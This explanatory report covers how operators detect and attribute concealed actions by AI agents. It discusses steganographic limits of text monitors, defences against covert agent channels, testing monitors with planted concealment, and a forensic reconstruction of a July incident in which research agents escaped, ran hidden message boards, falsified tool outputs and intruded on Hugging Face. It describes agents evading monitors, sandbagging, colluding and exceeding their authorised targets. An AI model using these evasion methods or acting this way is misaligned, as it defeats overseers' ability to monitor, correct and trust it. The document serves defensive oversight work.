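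Suppose the warden may never raise a false alarm. The warden then has to pass every message that an innocent writer could send, and misses a hidden message whenever the text that carries it is one of these. Call the probability of a miss β. Sorting messages into "pass" and "flag" discards information, so it can't increase the relative entropy. After the sorting, innocent messages pass with probability 1 and the others with probability β, which leaves a relative entropy of log₂(1/β). This can't exceed *e*, and therefore

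β ≥ 2^(−e)

At *e* = 0.1 bits, if the warden must never flag an innocent message, it misses at least 93% of hidden messages, whatever test it uses. If it may wrongly flag 5% of innocent messages, the same argument gives a miss rate of at least 83%.

### Why long records help

For independent messages, the relative entropies add up. A hundred messages at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits, and the lower bound on the probability of missing the whole series falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. The bound allows for a detector that does this well but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

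Suppose agents end each task with either "Done" or "Finished". Innocent agents use the two words equally often, but an agent with something to hide uses "Done" 60% of the time. A monitor that must never raise a false alarm can't catch this agent, however long the record, because an innocent agent could produce any sequence of the two words. If rare false alarms are acceptable, the monitor can flag any 1,000-line record with more than 550 uses of "Done". An innocent agent would write "Done" about 500 times in 1,000 lines, with a standard deviation of 16, and the other agent about 600 times. The monitor would therefore wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 innocent records and miss fewer than one in 1,000 of the other agent's. With only 100 lines and a threshold of 55, both error rates are roughly one in six.

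In *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, Song, Kong and You criticise Cachin's definition. They argue that the relative entropy of a single message is not enough to judge a scheme, because the sample size and the number of values a message can take greatly affect security.

This is another reason to keep logs for a long time and to pool the messages from many short runs of one agent. The agent can respond by signalling less. If it uses "Done" 55% of the time instead of 60%, the monitor needs four times as many lines for equally strong evidence. Real messages are also not independent, since an agent that settles on a phrase tends to repeat it, so 1,000 lines may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

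The monitor also needs innocent messages for comparison. An operator can generate them by running the same model on the same inputs many times in an environment with no one to signal to. This requires the exact model version, settings and inputs, which a good provenance record contains. A company that receives messages from another firm's agent can usually compare them only with earlier ones, so an ordinary model update can look like a suspicious change in style.

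Even with a good sample of supposedly innocent output for comparison, a test can miss hidden messages. If the model hides something in every run, the sample contains it too. The test also covers only the features someone chose to measure, so counting words won't reveal a message in the order of a list.

### When the text gives nothing away

If *e* is zero, the bound on the miss rate is 100%. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) calls a system perfectly secure when texts with a hidden message have exactly the same probability distribution as texts without one. No statistical test of the text can do better than guessing against such a system, no matter how long the record is.

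Such systems are possible in theory because innocent writers make arbitrary choices. Someone who could equally well write "Done" or "Finished" might toss a coin to decide. A hidden message that looks like a series of coin tosses can replace the real tosses without changing how often each word appears. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents perfectly secure systems for sources whose next output depends only on a limited stretch of the past. With long enough blocks of text, the amount of hidden information approaches the entropy of the innocent text, which is the maximum possible. The proofs need some assumptions about the innocent text, and the paper shows that steganography faces basic computational limits without them.

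In principle, language models fit this theory well, since they normally choose each token at random using probabilities they have just computed. In practice, though, *NEST* reported in February 2026 that then-current frontier models could hide a result they had calculated, but that every model failed on every type of task when it had to reason and hide the reasoning at the same time. By June, *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had concluded that the main barrier for frontier agents with tools had become whether separate agents would settle on compatible schemes, rather than their ability.

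Operators should therefore not rely on a monitor that only reads text. They can still reduce the number of arbitrary choices, change the text before it arrives, or watch what the receiver does.

### Reasoning that is unwritten or hard to read

A monitor may be unable to follow an agent's reasoning because some of it was never written down, rather than because the text hides a message. For example, Claude Mythos Preview considered how to get past a grader but wrote nothing about it. Testing the wording of the text can't reveal such unwritten reasoning.

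Other reasoning is written out but hard to understand. The message that started the July board consisted of a few abbreviations, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought it would be hard to understand without more context. Yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. The board also held at least 5,855 files, which the agents had encoded and split into pieces. The investigators could decode 4,489, and most of the rest were corrupted or incomplete, which suggests faulty transfers more than secrecy.

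*NEST* separates steganographic reasoning, which reads like ordinary text, from ciphered reasoning, which a reader can see is in code. It counts a case as successful steganography only if the monitor misses it and the model also fails the same problem when it must answer immediately or after writing only meaningless filler. Without the second condition, a model that solved the problem internally could get credit for hiding its work in the text.

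An operator can run a similar check by rewriting the agent's reasoning in plain words and letting the agent continue from the new version. If the agent does as well as before, it probably didn't need anything hidden in the original wording. If it does worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information, or the rewriting may have lost a detail the agent needed. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) discusses the limits of this check in an appendix and proposes a different measure, the "steganographic gap", based on the idea that a text with a hidden message is more useful to a reader who can decode it than to one who can't.

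### Four defences compared

| Defence | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate copies of shared services; less cooperation between agents | Doesn't suit agents that must work together or use the public web |
| Rewriting content | A model call for each message, and some lost detail | Leaves the choice of facts, numbers and code |
| Statistical tests | Long records and a sample of innocent messages | Can't find perfect concealment, or patterns that nobody tests for |
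| Watching for coordinated behaviour | Records from all the agents, and comparison runs | Copies of one model often act alike without any contact |

Isolation is the best place to start because it works no matter how the agents encode their messages. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package repository from its research containers and placed two independent layers of network control around high-risk workloads. Dana's firm could more simply give each run its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. But any agent with access to the web can still communicate with others through somebody else's site, as OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki.

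Agents that have to cooperate need an official channel that the operator logs, so that any other contact between them is easier to recognise as unauthorised. They may still communicate outside it. OpenAI trains its models to use a collaboration tool, and it believes the habit of improvising channels grew out of this training, which rewarded working with other agents.

On an official channel, a separate model can rewrite each message before passing it on. This is the most direct answer to perfect concealment, because it can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Hidden information can still survive in anything the rewriter can't freely change, such as file names, figures or code. It can also survive in the order of a list. A sender can arrange five findings in 120 orders, which is enough to encode 6.9 bits, unless the rewriter sorts them alphabetically. The log should contain both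 versions of each message, because the rewriter can introduce errors and investigators will need the original to know what the sender wrote. The rewriter should preferably be a different model from the agents, since a copy of the sender might recognise a hidden message and preserve it.

Statistical tests take little effort to run once the logs exist, and an operator can apply a new test to old records. But as with detectors of agents' writing, most flags will be false alarms if hidden messages are rare, so a positive result should only prompt a closer look at the pair of runs.

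The remaining option is to look at what agents do. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of a procurement platform where competing suppliers' agents submit bids. The agents could rig the auction even if every bid is well formed and no single transcript is incriminating. The platform can't inspect the suppliers' models, so it has to look for patterns across all the agents' bids. An operator that controls the models can also examine their internal activity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes probes that perfectly separated collusion from innocent behaviour for schemes like those in their training data, but did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

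Similar behaviour is weak evidence of contact when the agents are copies of one model. On the July board, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Greenblatt and colleagues believe that the second did not get the idea from the first. Before calling a pattern suspicious, an operator should check how often it appears among runs that had no way to communicate. If two isolated runs choose the same unusual package 60% of the time, the same match between two connected runs is almost no evidence that they communicated.

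The evidence is much stronger when an agent acts on something it had no visible way of knowing. Suppose one run at Dana's firm creates a random access token, and another run uses it an hour later, although no logged message or file available to the second run contains it. The second run could not have guessed the token, so the token must have travelled by a route that the firm doesn't record, either directly between the runs or through a third party. Investigators can then link the two runs and look for the route, even if they never decode a message.

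## Testing whether concealment would be caught

Dana's firm could have an outside log, a separate identity for every run and a monitor that reads the agents' messages, and still not know whether these would expose an agent that tried to hide something. A month without alerts is weak evidence that they would, because successful concealment doesn't trigger any. To find out, the firm needs someone to hide things on purpose and count how many the safeguards detect.

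### Three claims to test separately

A company that says its system would catch concealment is really making three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete and intact | Carry out a known list of actions and look for each one in the record; alter copies of the log and run the usual checks | Share of actions recorded; share of alterations detected |
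| The monitor notices concealment | Mix runs that contain planted concealment with honest runs | Share of planted runs flagged at a fixed false-alarm rate; time until a person sees the alert |
| An investigator names the right run | Give an investigator an artifact and the records, but not the answer | Shares of right, wrong and "can't tell" answers |

Testing the record doesn't require an AI agent. A script can carry out several hundred actions in every place where an agent could act, while a separate machine keeps a list of them. The alterations made to the log should include the most thorough ones its design is supposed to expose, because almost any log would look good if tested only with careless edits.

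In the investigator's test, "can't tell" is a much better answer than a wrong name, which could get an innocent person accused. Some of the artifacts should come from people, or from runs missing from the records. Otherwise, an investigator who always names the most likely run will look more reliable than they are.

Good results on each test can still add up to a mediocre system. Suppose the record covers 94% of concealed acts, which is the top of the range estimated for OpenAI's monitoring in July. If the monitor flags 95% of those and investigators name the right run for 90% of the flagged ones, the share that the firm attributes correctly is

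0.94 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

so one act in five goes unattributed.

### Planting known acts

The testers who plant the concealed acts should not also run the monitor. They should work in a closed environment, such as a copy of the firm's systems with fake credentials and no internet access. Otherwise an agent may contact outsiders, as one did in AISI's July exercise when it approached the maintainers of a real project. The acts should cover all four ways of breaking the chain of evidence, and the testers should keep the list of acts where neither the agents nor the reviewers can read it.

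The testers also have to confirm that each act took place, because an agent may fail at what it was told to do or wrongly report success. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company rebuilt several of its internal services in software and inspected their state after each run, so the result didn't depend on the agent's account.

Each planted run needs a matched honest run with the same task, model, settings and tools. Without one, a monitor might score well by recognising the test materials. OpenAI started from its employees' real coding sessions and removed the secret instructions from each transcript before the monitor read it. Some honest runs should contain innocent events such as a crash or a routine deletion of old logs, since a monitor is most likely to mistake these for concealment.

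Reviewers should not know which runs are planted, or how many. A reviewer who has heard that half the runs contain misconduct will read far more carefully than one who expects it in one run in ten thousand. The most realistic test mixes planted runs into the normal review queue over several weeks.

A test should give the monitor only the information it will have in real use. In AISI's long simulated cybersecurity runs with GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. A customer that tested its monitor on complete reasoning and then relied on those summaries would get much worse results than in the test.

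Finally, the firm should set the false-alarm rate before anyone looks at the planted runs. It can choose the monitor's threshold using one group of honest runs and measure the false-alarm rate on another. If the testers choose the threshold afterwards, they can lower it until the monitor catches every planted run and report perfect detection.

A combined score doesn't replace a detection rate measured at a fixed false-alarm rate. OpenAI summarises some of its results with g-mean², the share of guilty runs that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent runs that it passes. A monitor that flags 99% of guilty runs and passes 90% of innocent ones scores 0.891, the same as one that flags 90% and passes 99%. But on 50,000 innocent runs, the first raises 5,000 false alarms and the second raises 500.

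### Sixty trials without a miss

Suppose the monitor flags all 60 planted runs. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰

The chance of a perfect score in 60 trials falls to 5% when the true miss rate, *m*, is about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%. For any number of trials without a miss, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

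To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm needs 299 trials without a miss, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. A single miss in 60 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. In some of its monitoring tests, OpenAI doesn't report results based on fewer than three positive cases. That minimum is sensible but low, since three detections out of three are compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

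The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers ran six scenarios ten times each, and the monitor always caught or always missed a given scenario, they would effectively have only six trials, and the upper limit would be 39%. This worry is realistic because Anthropic found, in one of its tests of Claude Opus 5, that the model's undetected successes came mostly from a small number of the 24 tasks. Testers therefore learn far more from running sixty different scenarios than from running a few scenarios sixty times in total.

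### A thousand reviews a day

A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of honest runs may sound accurate. At a company whose agents complete 50,000 honest runs a day, it produces

0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000

unnecessary reviews a day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. If five more runs a day contain concealment and the monitor flags them all, only about one flag in 200 is right. Reviewers who have cleared 199 innocent runs may well skim the next one, so a detection rate measured on fresh reviewers is unlikely to last.

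A company that has about 50,000 honest runs a day and can review 50 flagged runs needs a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms, so the honest sample usually has to be much larger than the planted one. If a monitor flags 20 of 1,000 honest runs, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%, or roughly 600 to 1,500 reviews a day.

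Companies can reduce the load on human reviewers by adding stages. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's system, in which probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents decide whether a case needs human review. But each stage can discard real cases. If the first stage flags 95% of concealed runs and the second passes on 90% of those, people see only about 86% of the concealed runs.

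A test of whether concealment would be caught has to check whether each alert reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to commit sabotage and hide it, sometimes kept the alert below the priority that pages the security team. A test that counted any flag as a detection would have missed this.

### What sabotage evaluations measure

Developers also publish a related test, the sabotage evaluation. An agent receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, with instructions to complete both without arousing suspicion. A monitor then reviews the run. The agent succeeds if it completes the harmful task and the monitor doesn't flag it. In 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models on SHADE-Arena, an early version that also required the agent to complete the ordinary task. None succeeded more than 30% of the time.

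In 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in roughly 4–5% of SHADE-Arena runs when the monitor had access to its reasoning, according to Anthropic. In LinuxArena, which uses realistic software environments, it succeeded in under 1% of runs against a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with access to the full transcript. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra almost never evaded a monitor that had access to its reasoning and actions and was tuned to miss as little as possible. However, when Astra deliberately did poor work on software tasks and hid the fact, the first stage of OpenAI's production monitor caught only 2.1% of cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, but that monitors with access to its actions as well still catch particular sabotage attempts.

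A monitor can miss more than 5% of sabotage even when the agent's success rate is 5%, because the agent also fails whenever it can't complete the harmful task. If an agent completes the task in 10 of 100 runs and the monitor misses five of those 10, the success rate is 5%, but the monitor has missed half of the sabotage that took place. For LinuxArena, Anthropic also reports that the monitor caught nearly all the completed attempts, which is much more useful to know.

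These evaluations also test only the monitor. They give it the full transcript of a single run, minus the secret instructions, so they don't test whether a real record would be complete or whether an investigator could find the right run among thousands. Finding the run is a separate problem from detecting concealment in it. For example, a complete record would still link the deliberately poor work to the right run, but it might not show that the agent could have done better.

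### Ability and inclination

Sabotage evaluations measure whether an agent can hide something when told to. Tests of inclination give the agent a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, without asking it to, and measure how often it does. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) assessed ability and inclination separately. It was moderately confident both that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

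Inclination and ability can move in opposite directions. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Yet Astra is considerably better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Ability matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an attribution system, because it determines whether they can conclude anything when the system finds no evidence. Inclination affects how often the system will face a real attempt at concealment.

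Inclination tests need many runs. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 60 runs would have about a 90% chance of finding no falsified labels.

Their results also depend on the monitor. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation, and a monitor that judged misbehaviour from their reasoning gave Astra 34 serious flags and Sol 73. But Astra's reasoning tends to contain less incriminating information. The monitor would have given about the same number of flags to each model if both had seriously misbehaved in 0.2% of tasks and it had caught 67% of Sol's cases and 31% of Astra's. Part of the improvement is probably real, since Astra also did better in the test based on the Hugging Face incident, but the flags alone can't show how much.

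### When agents recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. When AISI asked Claude Opus 5 to tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of it, the model was right for 95% of the pairs. When it wasn't asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention when it recognises a test, so the number of mentions is a poor guide to how often a model recognises one.

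This seriously weakens inclination tests. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Testers can measure how realistic their runs are. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real run from a pair, one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that perfect realism would give. OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol after leaving out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

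Recognizing a test doesn't always make an agent behave better. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. An agent could therefore also behave worse in a test than in real work.

The objection is much weaker against the other tests. Scripts and people can plant the acts used to test the record and the investigators, so no model has to believe the situation is real. In an ability test, the agent knows it is supposed to hide something, though it might still fail on purpose to look harmless.

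### Weak attackers

A monitor looks strong if the attacker is bad at hiding. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor with access only to the models' actions caught Astra more often than it caught Sol. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully, so the higher detection rate didn't mean that the monitor had improved. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz discusses an Anthropic test that didn't draw out the model's full ability, which made Anthropic less confident in the result. He adds that a model has an incentive to fail such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models might be better at covert action than the company believes.

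Testers can respond by giving the attacker more help than a real agent would have. In one of Anthropic's test conditions, the monitor can't see the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI gives some agents step-by-step guidance. Human experts should also play the attacker, because a METR researcher who played a misbehaving model at Anthropic defeated monitors that METR doubted a model could defeat. Testers should report how many of the planted acts the attacker completed. A good result is evidence only about attackers no stronger than the one tested, so they should repeat the test whenever a more capable model arrives.

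### Concealment on instruction

An agent ordered to hide something plans for it from the start. Real concealment may begin halfway through a task, when the agent meets an obstacle, and may look quite different. One of OpenAI's tests suggests that mentioning a monitor can make an agent harder to catch even without an order to hide. The company told Astra to attack a decoy service and said that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer of the attacks than the 100% it caught without the warning. In another OpenAI test, a similar warning made no clear difference to how often a monitor noticed deliberately wrong answers. Testers should therefore include a condition that tells the agent about the monitor but doesn't order it to hide anything.

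Real incidents let developers test monitors on behaviour that nobody instructed. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Business Today reports that in a replay of the July activity, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. A case from September is better evidence because the monitor detected it live. It flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

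Instructed tests and replays don't cover kinds of concealment that nobody has thought of. The best available check is for people to read a random sample of real runs that the monitor passed, using records that the agents could not edit. This check will rarely find anything if concealment is rare, but it doesn't depend on anyone predicting how an agent would hide its actions.

### When to withhold approval

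An assessor should withhold approval if any of the following is true:

- An action on the testers' list is missing from the record, and nobody can explain why.
- The testers altered or removed log entries that the design is supposed to protect, and the usual checks found nothing wrong.
- The number of independent trials is too small for the claim, such as 60 trials for a miss rate below 1%.
- The testers chose the alarm threshold after seeing the planted runs.
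- The false-alarm rate would produce more reviews than the staff can do carefully.
- The monitor saw more during the test than it will see in use, or it fails when the agent's reasoning is short or missing.
- Alerts about planted acts reached nobody, or arrived too late for anyone to intervene.
- An investigator confidently named an innocent run or person.
- The attacker completed so few of the planted acts that the monitor had little to miss.
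- The model, the monitor or the agents' permissions have changed substantially since the test.
- The main evidence is that agents behaved well in tests they could have recognised.

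## Reconstructing who did what after an incident

A test comes with an answer key, but after a real incident investigators have only what the agents and the recorders left behind, and some of it disappears quickly. They should work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the evidence by copying any logs, disks and memory that the agents or the clean-up could destroy.
2. Stop the runs, including any that scheduled jobs would start later.
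3. Make an inventory of the artifacts the runs left, inside and outside the organisation.
4. Build a timeline.
5. Match records that different parties kept independently.
6. State how confident the findings are and what is missing.

The first two steps can conflict, because agents may keep doing damage while responders copy files. Cutting off an agent's network access and pausing its container usually helps, since a paused container keeps its memory but can't run anything.

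### What Hugging Face could establish alone

When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blames an autonomous system of AI agents but says that the company did not know which model powered them. It suggests either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open model with no restrictions. Most of the agents actually ran an unreleased research model inside OpenAI, a possibility the disclosure did not include. An early report should therefore leave room for a source that nobody has thought of. A wrong guess could also have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

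Hugging Face's later technical timeline, whose summary Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents had been working from a sandbox run by a customer of Modal, and much of the raw material came from there. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, recovered their commands from these logs, and matched them with records from its own platform. An open-weight model, GLM-5.2, deciphered most of what the agents had encrypted.

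The agents had full control of the sandbox, so they could have altered its logs. This matters less for actions that also appear in Hugging Face's platform records, because the agents would have had to change both sets of records in the same way. For preparations that did not involve Hugging Face, the sandbox logs were the company's only source.

Even a good reconstruction from the victim's side left unclear how many agents took part and what they were trying to do. The summary refers to "the agent", but there were about 700. They shared the sandbox and the stolen credentials, so from outside their work could look like that of one intruder. Hugging Face also inferred that the aim was to steal the solutions to a test, but investigators who later read the agents' reasoning found that most were looking for clues about how the scorer worked. The commands alone were compatible with either motive.

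### Copy first, then stop

OpenAI preserved some important evidence before cleaning up. When it took the compromised package repository offline on 5 July, it kept the storage. On 20 July it arranged to preserve files from an outside storage account before removing them from public view. Those files contained the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If responders had deleted the files to get stolen material off the internet, they would have lost one of their best clues.

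Rebuilding a machine also destroys any evidence on it that nobody has copied. According to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*, Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Responders also shouldn't stop a run by resetting its container if a reset deletes the latest part of the transcript, as at OpenAI.

OpenAI stopped the runs in stages over nine days. It stopped the active ExploitGym evaluations on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which had handled little traffic. A company can be sure it has stopped a model only if it knows where every copy and version is running, so it should prepare a list of these before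 an incident.

OpenAI also encrypted the model responsible for most of the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. That is a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the outside investigators, Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra, couldn't query the model. So they couldn't replay a run with a particular message removed to see whether the agent would still have joined in.

### What the agents left behind

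On 19 July, agents running a different model from the earlier ones reused a stolen signing key. They found the key in a part of OpenAI's package repository that anyone could read, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making access tokens.

An investigator who looked only at the runs from 19 July would have found agents with valid administrator credentials but no theft to explain how they got them. A finding should mention both the later agents that took the action and the earlier agents that supplied the credentials.

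In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and terminated six workloads that agents had created. The agents had left other artifacts as well. The table lists artifacts that OpenAI reports and how to handle each type.

| Artifact | Why it still matters | What responders should do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | They can let an agent back in after it loses its original credentials | Record who created each one and when, then remove it |
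| Stolen signing key | Anyone with a copy can create new credentials | Replace the key as well as deleting the copies |
| Message repositories | Later runs can find instructions, code and stolen data there | Copy the contents, then block access |
| Workloads | They can keep acting after the run that created them ends | Save memory and disk, then terminate them |
| Substituted software image | A later evaluation might load it as a trusted program | Compare its contents with the original and check who loaded it |
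| Public entry points to internal systems | Outsiders may be able to reach those systems | Close them and check past traffic |
| Files on outside services | Stolen data may remain public, sometimes in encrypted pieces | Ask the host to preserve them, then remove them |

The substituted image would have looked legitimate in a list of names, because agents had stored their own version under the name of an image that OpenAI used for testing. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload loaded it. Comparing a hash of the stored image with a hash of the original is a simple way to find such a substitution.

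For each artifact, investigators should identify the run that created it, the runs that read or used it, and anything those runs later created. They should then do the same for each new artifact until they find no more. Doing this for the signing key would have led them from the runs of 13 July to those of 19 July, and then to whatever the later agents did with their new access.

But a thorough inventory doesn't stop agents from making new artifacts. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed its clean-up in early July had fixed the problem, but agents set up their new message board two days later.

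### A timeline with missing timestamps

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct the times of individual actions in the time available. Greenblatt and his colleagues looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that each entry in the transcript took equally long:

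t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here *k* is the position of the action in the transcript, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the positions of the nearest entries with known times, *t*₁ and *t*₂. If entry 400 is timed at 14:00 and entry 500 at 14:10, the estimate for entry 430 is 14:03. But if the agent spent eight of those ten minutes waiting for a command at entry 410, entry 430 happened at nearly 14:09.

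To check the method, the investigators removed known times one at a time and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This was a fairly easy test, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of these times from neighbouring entries, and those estimates were off by no more than a few minutes.

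Estimated times are good enough for the general course of events but not for every claim about who did something first. One search found what looked like a falsified tool call that seemed to predate the message board. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was far off, or that the entry wasn't tampering at all. A claim that one agent learned a method from another needs better evidence than two estimated times, such as a transcript that shows the second agent reading the first one's message.

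The method also relies on tool outputs, which some of these agents had learned to falsify. An agent that faked the date could shift the estimated times of the surrounding events. The investigators discarded times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end. This check would catch a fake time that was off by days, but probably not one off by three minutes.

Falsified tool calls also make the content of a timeline unreliable. Investigators should mark every entry after an agent's preparations as unconfirmed until they find a matching record elsewhere, such as a file the recorded command created or a request in another company's log.

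People who agree on every event can also disagree about when an intrusion began. Mexico Business News relays a claim that the agents were inside Hugging Face for about three days before the company detected them. That figure fits if the count starts on the morning of 10 July, when an agent found working credentials. Counting from early on 11 July, when agents first read files from a Hugging Face server, gives about two and a half days until the last action in the company's timeline. A timeline should state which event it treats as the start of the intrusion.

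### How the two investigations met

For several days, both companies were investigating parts of the same incident without knowing it.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about its package repository and sees no connection |
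| 20 July | Says that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and that it has seen the same hostname and outside account | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacts the company |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role publicly |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) singles out the moment when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This suggested that both companies might be looking at the same attack. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also turned up the hostname of OpenAI's package repository and the outside storage account.

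Some of these clues are stronger than others. Some of the credentials the agents used, as well as a credential for the outside account, had been publicly available on the internet, so an unrelated attacker could have found them too. It is much harder to explain why an unrelated attack would involve the hostname of OpenAI's internal repository.

A standard way to combine such clues is to multiply the odds that two incidents are the same by a ratio for each clue:

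new odds = old odds × Pr[clue | same incident] / Pr[clue | different incidents]

Suppose the odds that the incidents are the same start at 1 to 100. The shared credentials and the shared account are each 20 times as likely if they are the same, and the hostname is 100 times as likely. Multiplying by all three ratios gives odds of 400 to 1. But OpenAI found the credentials among files from that very account, so these two clues are not independent. If investigators count them as one, the odds are 20 to 1, or about 95%. That is a strong reason to investigate further, but not proof. OpenAI was similarly careful in describing that day's finding, calling the activity "likely related". The transcripts later provided much stronger evidence because they contain the agents' own steps in the attack.

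Investigators should also distinguish agreement between records from agreement between reports. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, which relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details. Because the three reports are not independent of one another, their agreement should not be counted as three separate confirmations.

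The original records support one another. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 44% of the actions Hugging Face reconstructed (7,677) took place on 11 July. Traffic on the agents' message board, stored in OpenAI's repository, peaked on the same day. The matching dates prove nothing about any particular action, but they would be a surprising coincidence if the companies had been studying different attacks.

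### Tracing a hundred messages

The outside investigators also had to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check the coverage, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and looked for the runs that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

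On the third visit, OpenAI provided a new set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first. It had selected them with a simple search for the location of the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact tool call that wrote them. For six more they found the agent, or an agent whose script sent the message, but not the specific action. They couldn't trace one message at all. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to contain a small counting error.)

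Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra concluded from this that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because many transcripts had stretches missing. The first percentage indicates whether the investigators had the right agents, and the second indicates whether they could see what those agents did.

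A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. If 99 of 100 messages come from known agents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate but not a guarantee. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is about 86% to 97%.

The incomplete matches also show how records go missing. Three messages were dated after their apparent author's transcript ended, one of them by about three and a half hours. One agent wrote two other messages during a period that a container reset later erased. The reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so asking it what it had done would not have recovered the missing information. In its reasoning, the agent mentions finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

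Starting from the messages was important because reading a set of transcripts doesn't show which ones are missing. A message with no known author reveals a missing transcript. Investigators of other incidents can start from commits, accounts or files in the same way, and they should do so before drawing conclusions from the transcripts they have.

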